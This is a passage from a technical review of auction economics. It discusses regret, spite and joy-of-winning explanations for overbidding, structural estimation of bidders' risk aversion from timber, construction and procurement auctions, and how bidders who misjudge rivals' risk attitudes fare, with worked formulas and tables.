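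The effect did not appear in new data, however. Katuščák and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment with 624 students in Prague, and the announced feedback had no significant effect in any of them. One version copied the original procedure with higher stakes. Its slopes were 0.807 without feedback on the winning bid and 0.812 with it. Another version with four human bidders gave 0.756 and 0.785. Across these two versions, the estimated difference was about 0.02, with a standard error of the same size, so a small effect is possible, but one as large as the original is unlikely. The subject pools differed, but Katuščák and colleagues also found no systematic effect when they separately analysed undergraduates and students outside economics and business.

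They also point out that the test assumes bidders' expected regret depends on whether they will learn the winning bid. If it doesn't, announcing the feedback should not change their bids. A null result therefore counts against regret that depends on learning the winning bid, but it leaves open whether bidders feel regret when they only suspect that they missed a profitable win.

### Regret after repeated auctions

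In *Regret in auctions* (2006), Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok proposed regret as an explanation of overbidding, and in 2008 they published an experiment on feedback in repeated auctions. Subjects, only 20 in each feedback group, bid 100 times against two computer rivals, and each bid counted in ten auctions. Those who learned only about missed wins bid 76.6 per cent of their valuations on average, compared with 72.6 per cent for those who also saw how much less they could have bid and still won.

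In *Replication Report for "Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions"*, Long and Tong (2023) repeated this comparison online and in person at two universities, with at least 32 subjects per group each time.

| Experiment | Missed wins only | Missed wins and money left on the table | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 72.6% | 0.010 |
| Wisconsin, online | 74.2% | 72.7% | 0.216 |
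| Cornell, online | 74.8% | 72.5% | 0.115 |
| Wisconsin, in person | 74.4% | 72.6% | 0.120 |
| Cornell, in person | 74.6% | 71.2% | 0.045 |

Bids fell in all four replications, although only one result was statistically significant on its own. The precision-weighted average fall is 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9, so the effect is probably real and about half the original size.

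Feedback may change bids through learning rather than regret. A bidder who sees ten times that they could have won for less has learned something about how far to cut the next bid. Katuščák and colleagues reviewed studies of repeated auctions, and most of these found no effect of feedback in the first round, before subjects had any results to learn from.

In *Soft-Floor Auctions*, a more recent paper, Bergemann, Breuer and colleagues use an experiment to try to separate regret from risk aversion by changing the auction format. Bidders can accept an opening price and enter an ascending auction. If nobody accepts, the seller considers lower bids under first-price rules. Bidders who fear regret will pay a premium to enter the ascending auction, where there is nothing to regret, so the seller should earn more than in a first-price auction. If bidders are risk-averse, the seller should earn less.

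According to the trade publication PPC Land, the experiment had 244 subjects, and an opening price of 52 raised revenue by 14 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that regret, not risk aversion, causes overbidding. But they also found that many subjects accepted any opening price up to their valuation, which is more than the regret model predicts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that risk aversion is not the only cause of overbidding than that regret is the cause instead.

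*Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices*, a 2017 study of online auctions, divided bidders into 47 segments and estimated each segment's winner and loser regret from its bids. Segments with higher estimated winner regret also had higher estimated loser regret, which the study attributes to some people being more emotional than others. In a first-price auction, this correlation would hide much of the variation in regret between people. Regret affects the bid only through the ratio (1 + γ)/(1 + α), so someone with α = γ = 2 bids the same as someone who feels no regret.

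### Spite

A spiteful bidder's utility is

own profit − s × the rival's profit,

where s measures the strength of the spite. John Morgan, Ken Steiglitz and George Reis derived equilibria for such bidders in 2003. In a second-price auction, a spiteful bidder has a reason to bid above their valuation, because if they lose, their bid may set the price the winner pays. The danger is that they win and pay too much.

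With two equally spiteful bidders and valuations uniform between 0 and 100, suppose the rival uses the bid function β, and consider a bidder with valuation v who bids as though it were z. Raising z slightly wins against a rival with valuation z, which brings a profit of v − β(z) and takes away the rival's profit of z − β(z). It also raises the price for every rival with a valuation above z. Setting the sum of these effects to zero gives

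v − β(z) + s[z − β(z)] + s(100 − z)β′(z) = 0.

In equilibrium z = v, and the solution is

b = v + s(100 − v)/(1 + 2s).

Overbidding is largest at low valuations, where the bidder will probably lose anyway, and disappears at a valuation of 100. Similar steps give bids of (1 + s)v/(2 + s) in the first-price auction and (1 + s)v²/200 in the all-pay auction, so spite raises bids in all three formats.

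The effect of spite on prices depends on what the bidder resents. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, describe a 2007 model in which losers care about the winner's payment instead of the winner's profit. This lowers expected prices in the first-price auction.

*Asymmetric Information about Rivals' Types in Standard Auctions* (Andreoni, Che and Kim, 2005; published 2007) reports the main experiment on spite. Groups of four bidders played three auctions with the same set of valuations. Each bidder knew only their own valuation in the first auction, also knew one rival's in the second, and knew all of them in the third. They saw no results until all three auctions were over. In a second-price auction, knowing rivals' valuations should not change the bid of someone who cares only about profit. A spiteful bidder who knows that a rival has a higher valuation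 should bid more, because this can raise the price the winner pays with little danger of winning.

The 40 second-price subjects bid their valuations about 78 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about their rivals, but only 58 per cent when they knew everything. When subjects could see one rival's valuation and it was higher than their own, they overbid in 31.6 per cent of cases, compared with 13.8 per cent before they saw it. More than 90 per cent of the overbids stayed below the higher valuation, so the overbidder would still lose if that rival bid truthfully. Underbidding declined with practice, as would be expected of mistakes, but overbidding didn't. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 40 said that they had overbid, and half of those volunteered that they wanted to reduce the winner's earnings.

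Spite also varied between people. Andreoni and colleagues estimated how strongly each subject's bids responded to the other valuation they could see. When that valuation was higher than their own, 15 of the 40 subjects raised their bids significantly in response, and four lowered them. Few of the frequent overbidders also overbid when they had the higher valuation, as they would have if they had a general habit of bidding too much.

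The best objection to spite as an explanation of overbidding comes from ascending auctions. With two bidders, the price at which one drops out is the price the other pays, so a spiteful bidder should stay in beyond their valuation by the same amount as in a second-price auction. But Filiz and Ozbay cite two experiments in which bids in English auctions did not differ from the standard prediction. Someone who overbids in a sealed auction may not have realised that they could win at a loss, while in an ascending auction each step above their valuation makes that danger plain. This can explain overbidding by people who know nothing about their rivals, but not why Andreoni's subjects overbid more once they knew they were likely to lose.

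A weaker form of spite fits both findings better. Aradhye and colleagues assume that bidders maximise their own profit first and reduce a rival's profit only when doing so costs them nothing. In a second-price auction, a bidder who doesn't know the rivals' valuations then bids truthfully, because any overbid might win at a loss, while one who knows that they will lose pushes the price up to just below the winning bid. This model doesn't explain the 13.8 per cent of overbids made without information.

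Even this weak spite gives bidders a reason not to bid truthfully in almost every auction. Aradhye and colleagues prove that truthful bidding remains optimal only if the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a fixed price, so that no loser can affect what the winner pays. If the rules must also treat all bidders alike, or sell only to the highest bidder, the seller can never sell the item.

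The examples of spite come from spectrum auctions. In Israel's 2020 auction, the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle, and its chief executive wrote that the others "chose to hurt us". Telephone companies also compete for customers after the auction, so a company may push up a rival's costs because it expects to profit later, and its bids could look the same as bids made out of spite.

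### Joy of winning

The simplest model of joy of winning keeps the bonus w that Cox and colleagues added to the winner's utility but drops their threshold, so a risk-neutral winner gets v − b + w. A second-price bidder should then bid v + w. In a first-price auction with N risk-neutral bidders who all have the same bonus, and valuations uniform from zero, the equilibrium bid is

b = (N − 1)v/N + w.

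If winning carries a bonus worth w, everyone bids w more, so the seller receives the whole bonus in money. But in an all-pay auction with two bidders and valuations up to 100, a bidder with valuation v bids only wv/100 more, so bids hardly change at low valuations.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey compared explanations for overbidding in 2002, including joy of winning. They fitted joy of winning and constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) together to first-price bids, using a quantal response model in which bidders make random errors but make costly ones less often. Andreoni and colleagues report that the fit gave a risk exponent of about 0.5 and no significant joy of winning.

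Andreoni's own first-price auctions support this result. When everyone knows all the valuations, the bidder with the highest one only has to match the second-highest. If winning carried a bonus w, the runner-up would bid up to their valuation plus w, and the leader would have to match that bid. Leaders' bids instead followed the runner-up's valuation almost exactly. Subjects overbid only when they were uncertain about a rival, and the amount corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8.

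A fixed bonus also implies that people with low valuations should bid more than the item is worth to them. With four bidders and w = 5, everyone with a valuation below 20 should do so, and these people would make a fifth of all bids. Katuščák's replication of the regret experiment allowed such bids, but only 45 of 960 bids were above the bidder's valuation. Two of the 96 subjects made 20 of those 45, bidding above their valuation every time. A few people may therefore value winning highly, but most showed no sign of a large fixed bonus.

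Second-price auctions give more support to the idea that spite or the wish to win affects bidding. In an experiment that David Cooper and Hanming Fang published in 2008, subjects received noisy signals about a rival's valuation and overbid more often when it seemed close to their own. Cooper and Fang thought this fitted a modified joy of winning better than spite, because people seemed to enjoy beating an equal, though they also thought limited reasoning was important. Aradhye and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence of spite, on the grounds that subjects overbid when they thought the rival's valuation was much higher. The two motives are hard to separate with noisy signals, because both give a bidder reason to overbid when the rival's valuation is only slightly higher.

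### The same first-price bid from different motives

Suppose a bidder with a valuation of 80 bids 53.3 in a first-price auction against one rival, compared with the risk-neutral benchmark of 40. Loser regret with α = 1, spite with s = 1, a joy-of-winning bonus of 13.3 or risk aversion with η = 0.5 could each produce this bid. In a second-price auction, the regretful bidder bids 80, the spiteful one 86.7 and the one who enjoys winning 93.3. The table also gives the equilibrium bids at a valuation of 20 and in the all-pay auction, assuming that both bidders have the same motive. In the all-pay auction, the regretful bidder minds only a missed win, not a wasted payment.

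| Motive | First-price, v = 20 | First-price, v = 80 | Second-price, v = 20 | Second-price, v = 80 | All-pay, v = 20 | All-pay, v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 10.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 |
| Loser regret | 13.3 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 3.7 | 49.9 |
| Spite | 13.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 86.7 | 4.0 | 64.0 |
| Joy of winning | 23.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.3 | 4.7 | 42.7 |

Regret and spite lead to the same first-price bids at every valuation, so an experimenter needs another format to tell them apart. A second-price auction would also separate spite from joy of winning, because spite makes bidders overbid by less as their valuation rises, while joy of winning, modeled as a fixed bonus, raises every bid by the same amount.

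None of the three motives explains the dropouts in all-pay experiments, because each raises the bid at a valuation of 20. Risk aversion explains them better, at least in theory, because it lowers all-pay bids at low valuations and, according to an analysis that Bichler and colleagues cite, raises bids at high ones.

### Fitting rival motives to all-pay bids

All-pay auctions might therefore help to distinguish the motives, but most of the models have no formula for the equilibrium bid in this format. *Approaching the Overbidding Puzzle in All-Pay Auctions* (Ewert, Heidekrüger and Bichler, 2022) computes the equilibria instead, and compares anticipated regret with two versions of CRRA on the same data. It does not include spite or joy of winning.

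Their program starts with a trial value for the strength of the motive, such as a risk exponent, and computes the equilibrium bid function for it. It represents the bid function as a neural network and adjusts the network in small steps that raise expected utility. It then measures how far the computed bids are from the subjects' bids. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict which value is most likely to improve the fit, and the program tries that value next. This search method, Bayesian optimisation, is useful because each trial requires computing a new equilibrium.

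Ewert and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in individual bids that the equilibrium explains, and by the distance between the equilibrium and a quadratic curve fitted to the bids. They chose a quadratic because the first equilibria they computed had roughly that shape under every motive.

The data came from two earlier experiments. Kyle Hyndman, Erkut Ozbay and Pacharasut Sujarittanonta ran two-bidder auctions in which subjects received either full or partial feedback, and Diego Aycinena, Rimvydas Baltaduonis and Lucas Rentschler ran auctions with four bidders. Risk aversion fitted slightly better with two bidders and regret slightly better with four, but Ewert and colleagues call the differences "marginal". The two CRRA versions gave similar estimates of risk attitude. Ewert and colleagues considered all the models reasonable candidates because they all fitted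 well enough.

The estimated risk attitudes were closer to neutral when there were more bidders and when subjects got less feedback about the winning bid. A lasting dislike of risk should not depend on either. The two experiments used different subjects, which could explain why the estimates changed with the number of bidders. But the change with feedback occurred within one experiment, and looks more like regret or learning.

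Pezanis-Christou and Wu reached a different result with a model in which bidders don't work out a best reply. Instead, they choose the bid at which the expected regret from bidding too much equals that from bidding too little. If both regrets have the same weight, this rule gives the risk-neutral equilibrium bid in first-price and all-pay auctions. With unequal weights, it explained the effect of feedback on all-pay bids better than the regret model of Hyndman and colleagues. A good fit for a utility function is therefore weak evidence that subjects were maximising it.

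Ewert and colleagues also gave all the bidders in an auction the same parameter, so they compared how well different motives describe a group of identical people. But all-pay experiments have found dropouts and overbidders in the same groups. A single parameter fitted to such a group may predict intermediate bids that nobody made. Estimating a separate parameter for each subject would avoid this, but the equilibrium would then have to account for rivals with different utility functions.

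## Estimating bidders' risk attitudes from real auctions

An experimenter estimating a subject's risk exponent already knows the subject's valuation, but in a timber sale or a construction tender, only the bidders know what the item is worth to them. Economists who study these auctions must estimate valuations and risk attitudes from the same bids, and a high bid may come from a high valuation, strong risk aversion, or both.

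### Why bids alone are not enough

In a first-price auction with two bidders, a bid of 40 could come from a risk-neutral bidder with a valuation of 80 or from a bidder with η = 0.5 and a valuation of 60. Collecting more bids doesn't reveal which explanation is right, because both can produce the same distribution of bids. For example, bids are uniform between 0 and 50 if both bidders are risk-neutral and their valuations are uniform between 0 and 100, but also if both have η = 0.5 and their valuations are uniform between 0 and 75.

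The condition for a best bid shows what is missing. Solved for the valuation, it becomes

v = b + ηG(b)/g(b),

where G(b) is again the chance of winning and g(b) the rate at which it rises. An analyst can estimate both from past bids. In a widely used method from 2000, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong set η to 1 and calculate a valuation for every bid. If η is unknown, each value of η gives a different set of valuations, and all the sets fit the bids equally well.

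*Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* (Campo, Guerre and colleagues, 2002) proved that this problem remains even if all bidders share one CRRA utility function. It also proved that for any distribution of bids, there is a CRRA model that can explain it, and also a model with utility 1 − e^(−Ax). The CRRA result follows from the formula. The model requires calculated valuations to rise with bids, and they do if η is close enough to zero, because each valuation is then almost the same as the bid. A good fit to field bids is therefore no evidence for CRRA.

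### Varying the number of bidders

Suppose a third bidder joins and the distribution of valuations stays the same. The highest bid rises from 50 to 66.7 if everyone is risk-neutral, but only to 60 if everyone has η = 0.5.

The analyst can estimate η from such a change because the highest possible valuation is the same in both auctions. The formula gives this valuation as 50 + 50η with two bidders, and as 60 + 30η with three bidders and a highest bid of 60. The two are equal only if η = 0.5. According to the literature review in Zeithammer and Stich (2019), *Modeling Bidder Risk Preferences to Optimize Pricing*, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong showed in 2009 that analysts can use this kind of variation to recover the whole utility function without assuming CRRA.

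The method fails if the number of bidders depends on how valuable the item is, and good timber tracts presumably attract more bidders than poor ones. Chen, Gentry and colleagues (2025) allow for bidders who enter selectively, and show that an analyst can still test for risk neutrality if either the number of potential bidders or the cost of entering varies for reasons unrelated to the item's value. To estimate the utility function and the valuations, the analyst needs enough variation in both, and even then can narrow one constant only to a range.

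### Comparing auction formats

Risk attitudes don't affect bidding in ascending auctions if bidders know their valuations, so researchers can infer valuations directly from prices in those auctions. In the earlier example, first-price auctions earn 33.3 on average whether valuations go up to 100 or 75, while ascending auctions earn an average of 33.3 in the first case and 25 in the second.

Jingfeng Lu and Isabelle Perrigne used this idea in 2008 to study timber sales by the US Forest Service, which has used both formats. The Forest Service assigned auction rules at random in some sales, as Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014) note in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?* Without random assignment, the better tracts might have gone mostly to one format.

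But timber buyers may not know exactly how much usable wood a tract contains. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) show in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* that greater risk aversion lowers bids in second-price auctions when the value of winning is uncertain. Prices in ascending timber auctions may therefore also depend on bidders' risk attitudes.

Bidders may also be unsure how many rivals they face. In *Not Knowing the Competition*, Kong studied a government programme in which first-price auctions earned significantly more than English ones, and found evidence that this uncertainty mattered in combination with risk aversion. An analyst who assumed that bidders knew the number of rivals might attribute the whole revenue difference to stronger risk aversion.

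### Restricting the model

Campo and colleagues compare sales of items with different observable characteristics. They assume that the utility function has a known form with a few unknown parameters, and that a formula of the same kind relates one point in the distribution of valuations, such as the maximum, to the items' characteristics. If they drop either assumption, they cannot separate risk aversion from valuations.

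Even with both assumptions, the method needs a lot of data. For the least smooth distributions covered in the paper, halving the estimation error takes about 5.7 times as many observations, instead of the usual four. An application to Forest Service auctions found that bidders were fairly risk-averse.

*Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* (2016) reaches the opposite conclusion about Forest Service auctions, that bidders were close to risk-neutral. It allows for differences between tracts that bidders can see but the analyst can't. Ignoring these differences made bidders look much more risk-averse.

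Suppose half the tracts have unusually good wood, so all the bids on them are high. An analyst who doesn't know this and pools the tracts sees widely scattered bids. It then looks as if a risk-neutral bidder could have bid far below their valuation without losing much chance of winning. The actual bidders knew their rivals' bids would be close together, so they bid higher, which the analyst mistakes for risk aversion. The evidence of strong risk aversion in timber auctions is therefore weaker than the early estimates suggest.

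Some contracts allow a more direct measure of risk aversion. In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2019), construction firms bid a unit price for each material in a bridge maintenance project in Massachusetts. The firms bid lower unit prices on items with more uncertain quantities, which makes their revenue depend less on how much material the job turns out to need. A risk-neutral firm would care only about the expected quantities, so the way a firm divides its bid among items provides evidence of risk aversion that its total bid doesn't.

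### Different exponents for different firms

Zeithammer and Stich report that nearly all the methods they reviewed assume every bidder has the same risk preferences. The exception is Sandra Campo's 2012 paper, *Risk aversion and asymmetry in procurement auctions*, which lets firms differ in both cost and risk aversion. Her method requires an exact equality to hold between the firms' bids.

The equality is easiest to see in the earlier auction between a risk-neutral bidder and one with η = 0.5, who know each other's exponents. Both bid 57.8 at the highest valuation, 100. Let d₁ and d₂ be the densities of their bids at 57.8, which measure how often each bids close to that amount. The formula for valuations gives

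57.8 + η₁/d₂ = 100 = 57.8 + η₂/d₁,

so η₁d₁ = η₂d₂. The bidder with half the exponent bids close to the maximum twice as often.

This comparison identifies only the ratio of the exponents, since 0.8 and 0.4 would fit as well as 1 and 0.5. To find the exponents themselves, the analyst can compare the risk-neutral bidder's auctions against different opponents. Against another risk-neutral bidder, the highest bid is 50, and the formula puts the highest valuation at 50 + 50η₁. Against the cautious bidder, the formula puts it at 57.8 + 42.2η₁. The two valuations are equal only if η₁ = 1.

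Aryal and colleagues explain Campo's method with three firms that compete in pairs, but their equations compare firms only within each pair. Multiplying all the exponents by the same number leaves these equations true, so the equations alone can't determine the exponents. This mistake does not affect their own estimates, which come from fitting the full equilibrium to the data.

Campo applied her approach to public construction contracts in Los Angeles. In her summary of an earlier version, *Asymmetry and risk aversion within the independent private paradigm*, she reports that firms differed in risk aversion and became less risk-averse with experience. Zeithammer and Stich write that her 2012 method requires a characteristic that affects a firm's valuation but not its attitude to risk. Experience would not qualify if it makes firms less risk-averse.

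Aryal and colleagues studied 411 Russian government tenders from 2014 for printing paper. They divided the firms into three types by how often they bid, and assumed that firms of the same type had the same utility exponent and the same cost distribution. Only one firm bid in at least a tenth of the tenders.

| Type of bidder | Firms | Bids | Approximate η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 | 58 | 0.8 |
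| Occasional | 171 | 625 | 0.2 |
| Bid only once | 402 | 402 | 0.1 |

The frequent bidder submitted the lowest bids on average. If all the firms had the same costs, it should have bid the highest, because it was the least risk-averse and risk aversion lowers bids when the lowest price wins. Aryal and colleagues attribute its low bids to its lower costs, which outweighed the effect of its weaker risk aversion. They found no sign of the hidden differences between contracts that had distorted the timber estimates, as might be expected for a product as standard as paper.

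The estimates for the other firms are hard to believe as measures of risk aversion alone. A firm with η = 0.1 would value an even chance of a 10,000-rouble profit at only about 10 roubles, and a firm with η = 0.2 would value it at about 310 roubles. The model also assumes that firms know which types of rival they face in each tender. A firm that bids only once may not know this, and if it expects more competition than there is, it will bid low and look risk-averse.

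### Why a firm might bid cautiously

Campo and colleagues give two reasons why a firm might want to avoid the risk of losing an auction, even though its shareholders can reduce their own risk by spreading their money over many companies. The item may be worth a lot compared with the firm's assets, or the firm may have few other places to buy it. Both reasons apply to a sawmill that will run out of logs if it loses a timber auction.

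Chernomaz and Yoshimoto add that the employee who chooses the bid may have a bonus or promotion at stake. Even if the firm enters dozens of auctions, an employee who handles only one or two large ones a year can't count on good and bad luck averaging out. The exponent estimated from the firm's bids may then reflect that employee's incentives, and could change with a new manager or bonus scheme.

A firm's attitude toward risk may also change with its circumstances. *Bidding Models* (1977) analyzed more than 4,400 bids on 858 public projects in Massachusetts and found that contractors treated risk differently on small and large projects, and in good and bad years. Estimating a single exponent for each firm would hide these changes.

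### Testing the methods on known valuations

In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) tested estimation methods on laboratory bids, which let them compare the estimated valuations with the true ones. They used an experiment by Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin in which 18 business students had valuations drawn uniformly between $0 and $30. For each valuation, a student chose one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six.

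Bajari and Hortacsu first used the true valuations to estimate each student's exponent. The average was about 0.47 with three bidders and 0.78 with six. One student's exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.96. So the same students, with the same valuations, seemed much less risk-averse when they had more rivals.

Methods that rely on varying the number of bidders assume that this doesn't happen. If all the students had bid according to the two averages, an analyst who assumed a constant exponent would have estimated it at 0.24, lower than either average, and put the highest valuation at about $27 instead of $30.

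Bajari and Hortacsu then estimated the valuations from the bids alone. The standard method, which treats all bidders as identical and risk-neutral, worked well with six bidders. With three, many of the estimated valuations fell between $30 and $40, although no true valuation was above $30. They also tried a version that still assumes risk neutrality but estimates a separate bid distribution for each student. With three bidders, this reduced the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions from 18 percentage points to 4. With six, the gap rose from 5 points to 8, but the 8-point gap was not statistically significant.

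The estimates for individual students could still be wrong. The most aggressive bidder's estimated valuations were 23% too high, because the method assumed that this student was risk-neutral and so attributed the high bids to high valuations.

Bajari and Hortacsu meant their risk-averse model to give each student a separate exponent, using an early version of Campo's method. In two of the three sessions, the estimated exponents were negative, which would mean that utility falls as profit rises. The estimates also changed when they added or removed data points. They eventually set the exponent η to 0.5 for everyone, a typical value from earlier experiments. The resulting distribution of valuations did not differ significantly from the true one, though with three bidders the difference fell just short of significance. This shows that the method can recover valuations if the analyst already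 has a reasonable exponent, but not that it can estimate the exponents.

The working paper favours the risk-neutral model with separate bid distributions. Zeithammer and Stich, who cite the published 2005 version, say it favours a risk-averse model in which all bidders have the same preferences. Neither model estimates a separate risk exponent for each bidder.

Chernomaz and Yoshimoto had more success with two types of bidder. In their data, three students bid against each other, and then two of them combined and used the higher of their valuations. The third student kept the same valuation but faced one rival instead of two. Assuming risk neutrality again made the estimated valuations too high. When risk aversion was included, the more flexible models produced estimated distributions of valuations that did not differ significantly from the true ones. However, in one of the three sessions,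 average bids rose slightly when the number of competing bids fell from three to two, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Individual exponents are easier to estimate when the analyst knows the valuations and bidders have no human rivals. Zeithammer and Stich ran a laboratory experiment in which 48 buyers made offers to a computer seller, which accepted any offer above a hidden cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 70. If bidding is free, the best offer for a buyer with valuation v and exponent η is v/(1 + η), as in a first-price auction with two bidders. The estimated exponents for gains averaged 0.4 and ranged from 0.1 to 1, which is equivalent to coefficients of relative risk aversion that average 0.6 and range from 0 to 0.9. A buyer with a valuation of 50 would offer about 45 if the exponent were 0.1 and 25 if it were 1.

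Some of this range is probably estimation error, because Zeithammer and Stich estimated five parameters for each buyer from at most 22 decisions. In some rounds, buyers had to pay a fee to bid and could lose money. Three-quarters of the buyers were risk-seeking about losses, as Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner had assumed in their model of all-pay auctions.

### What goes wrong if the analyst assumes one exponent

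When the risk-neutral bidder and the one with η = 0.5 both value the item at 80, they bid 43.1 and 48.7, respectively. If an analyst correctly estimates each bidder's chance of winning but gives both an exponent of 0.75, the formula gives valuations of about 71 and 96. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the cautious bidder valued the item much more.

In the Russian tenders, assuming risk neutrality was the larger mistake. For a given bid, the difference between the bid and the firm's estimated cost is proportional to η. If a bid of 90 implies a cost of 60 for a risk-neutral firm, it implies a cost of 87 for a firm with η = 0.1. Because low bids imply low costs under risk neutrality, the risk-neutral model produced a low recommended maximum price, which it predicted would save the government 14.0 per cent. The model with separate exponents predicted that the same maximum price would raise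 the government's costs by 15.2 per cent.

Giving all the firms one exponent below 1 caused much less bias, although it overstated the frequent bidder's risk aversion. The bias was smaller partly because about 95 per cent of the bids came from the two groups with exponents of 0.1 and 0.2, so one low exponent was roughly right for almost all bids. Aryal and colleagues warn that the approximation may be worse in other markets. They see no reason to impose a common exponent, since estimating separate ones takes no more computing.

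## What happens when bidders misjudge or know each other's risk attitudes

A firm that bids only once, like many in the Russian paper tenders, may assume that its rivals share its attitude to risk. Bichler and colleagues compare an auction in which both bidders make this assumption with one in which both know each other's actual attitudes. The comparison is meant for isolated sales with two or three bidders, such as an offshore wind auction in Lithuania or a contract for a sewage plant in Peru. They judge all bidders by expected profit, including those who maximise something else.

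### When each bidder thinks the other is the same

False consensus is the belief that others share one's own preferences. Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, review evidence of it in tastes in art, wine and politics, and in attitudes to risk. Some false consensus is reasonable, because people who know nothing else about a population can treat their own taste as a sample of one. But in a 1994 experiment by Krueger and Clement, subjects gave their own preference nearly twice as much weight as an anonymous stranger's. Bichler and colleagues have no direct evidence that bidders think this way about rivals' utility functions, so their analysis shows what would follow if bidders did.

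Suppose valuations are uniform between 0 and 100. A risk-neutral bidder who thinks the rival is also risk-neutral bids 0.5v. The rival is in fact cautious, with η = 2/3, and wrongly thinks the first bidder is equally cautious, so the rival bids v/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6v.

The risk-neutral bidder wins if the rival's valuation is below five-sixths of their own, which has probability v/120. Winning earns them v/2, so their expected profit is v²/240, which averages 13.9 over all valuations. The cautious bidder earns only 0.4v from winning but wins more often, and always wins with a valuation above 83.3 because the risk-neutral bidder never bids more than 50. The cautious bidder's expected profit averages 15.4.

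| | Both bid 0.5v | One bids 0.5v, the other 0.6v |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the bidder who bids 0.5v | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| Profit of the other bidder | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Seller's revenue | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Item's average value to the winner | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Auctions won by the lower valuation | None | 1 in 12 |

The bidders lose 4.1 between them. The seller gets 3.6 of this, and the rest is lost because the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

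### Why this does not contradict Nash equilibrium

In equilibrium, no bidder can raise their own profit by changing only their own bids. The bidder who switches to 0.6v earns 15.4 instead of 16.7, as the theory requires. A bidder who deviates can still earn more than the rival, although Bichler and colleagues write that the deviating bidder must earn less, and compare the auction with rock-paper-scissors. In that game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who can't gain by deviating can't do better than the opponent either. In an auction, a bidder can earn more than the rival by lowering both bidders' profits, since the seller receives most of what they lose.

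This is especially clear for small deviations. A bidder who raises their bid from 0.50v to 0.51v loses only about 0.02, because the extra wins almost make up for the higher price. The rival loses 0.33, because the deviating bidder now wins some auctions that the rival would have won at a profit.

If one bidder bids kv, with k of at least 0.5, and the other bids 0.5v, their expected profits are

(1 − k)(50 − 25/(6k²)) and 25/(3k).

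The two bidders earn the same amount at k = 0.5 and again at about k = 0.73, where each earns only 11.4. Between these values, the more aggressive bidder earns more than the rival, and above 0.73 they earn less. Ockenfels and Selten's laboratory subjects had slopes below 0.73, so Bichler and colleagues note that a risk-neutral firm would have earned less than the subjects it bid against.

The firm couldn't have done anything about it. If a rival bids 0.6v, a bid of b wins with probability b/60, and (v − b)b/60 is largest at b = v/2. The risk-neutral bidder is therefore already making the best reply and would gain nothing from learning the rival's exponent, as long as the rival's bids stay the same. The only exception is that nobody should bid more than the rival's highest possible bid. This matters against a timid rival. If the rival bids 0.4v, anyone with a valuation above 80 should bid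 40. (Bichler and colleagues' proposition gives the best reply as v/200, but their derivation gives v/2.)

The cautious bidder's mistake costs more. They expect bids of up to 60, but a bid of 50 always wins. If they knew this, they would bid 0.6v up to a valuation of 83.3 and 50 above it, and their expected profit would rise from 15.4 to 16.2. Most of their shortfall from 16.7 therefore comes from misjudging the rival, and less than half a point from risk aversion.

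### When both know the truth

The table compares bidders' expected profits when they know each other's exponents with their expected profits under false consensus. Bichler and colleagues computed the first set, and the second follows from the formulas for k = 1/(1 + η). Each pair lists the cautious bidder's profit first and the risk-neutral bidder's second.

| Cautious bidder's η | First-price, false consensus | First-price, exponents known | All-pay, exponents known |
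|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16.6 and 15.8 | 16.4 and 16.0 | 16.6 and 15.6 |
| 0.80 | 16.2 and 15.0 | 16.0 and 15.4 | 16.6 and 14.6 |
| 0.75 | 16.0 and 14.6 | 15.8 and 15.1 | 16.5 and 13.9 |

The cautious bidder still earns more than the rival, but in the first-price auction with η = 0.8 the gap is half as large as under false consensus. Mutual knowledge helps the risk-neutral bidder, mainly because the cautious one stops bidding so high near the top. The cautious bidder does slightly worse, but the difference of 0.2 is not much larger than the error in the calculations. Bichler and colleagues found the same ranking with three bidders, whether one or two of them were risk-averse.

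Caution reduces profit here. In the first-price auction, both bidders earn less than the 16.7 each would earn if both were risk-neutral, and a cautious bidder could earn more by bidding less against these opponents. This doesn't settle whether an owner should give a bidding program a cautious utility function, because rivals may adjust to that choice.

In the all-pay auction, the cautious bidder (η = 0.8) loses almost nothing compared with the risk-neutral case, while the rival loses about two points. The cautious bidder saves money by bidding very little at low valuations. But this depends on how the model treats losses, so it is doubtful that the result describes risk aversion.

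Bichler and colleagues' false-consensus result for all-pay auctions has a related weakness. They assume that the aggressive bidder raises every bid by the same proportion. If this bidder bids 0.6v²/100 and the rival makes the risk-neutral bid, 0.5v²/100, the aggressive bidder earns 16.1 and the rival earns 13.8. Even a bidder who doubles the risk-neutral bid at every valuation earns more than the rival, 8.3 compared with 6.9. These bids are too high at low valuations to match either the theory of risk-averse bidding or the dropouts in all-pay experiments, so the result describes a bidder who overbids at every valuation, for whatever reason.

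### Projecting valuations instead of utility

People may also assume that rivals' valuations are similar to their own, even after an experimenter has told them how valuations are distributed. Breitmoser (2017), in *Knowing Me, Imagining You*, calls this type projection, where a bidder's "type" is their private information (in a private-value auction, their valuation). The paper argues that type projection explains overbidding better than risk aversion does.

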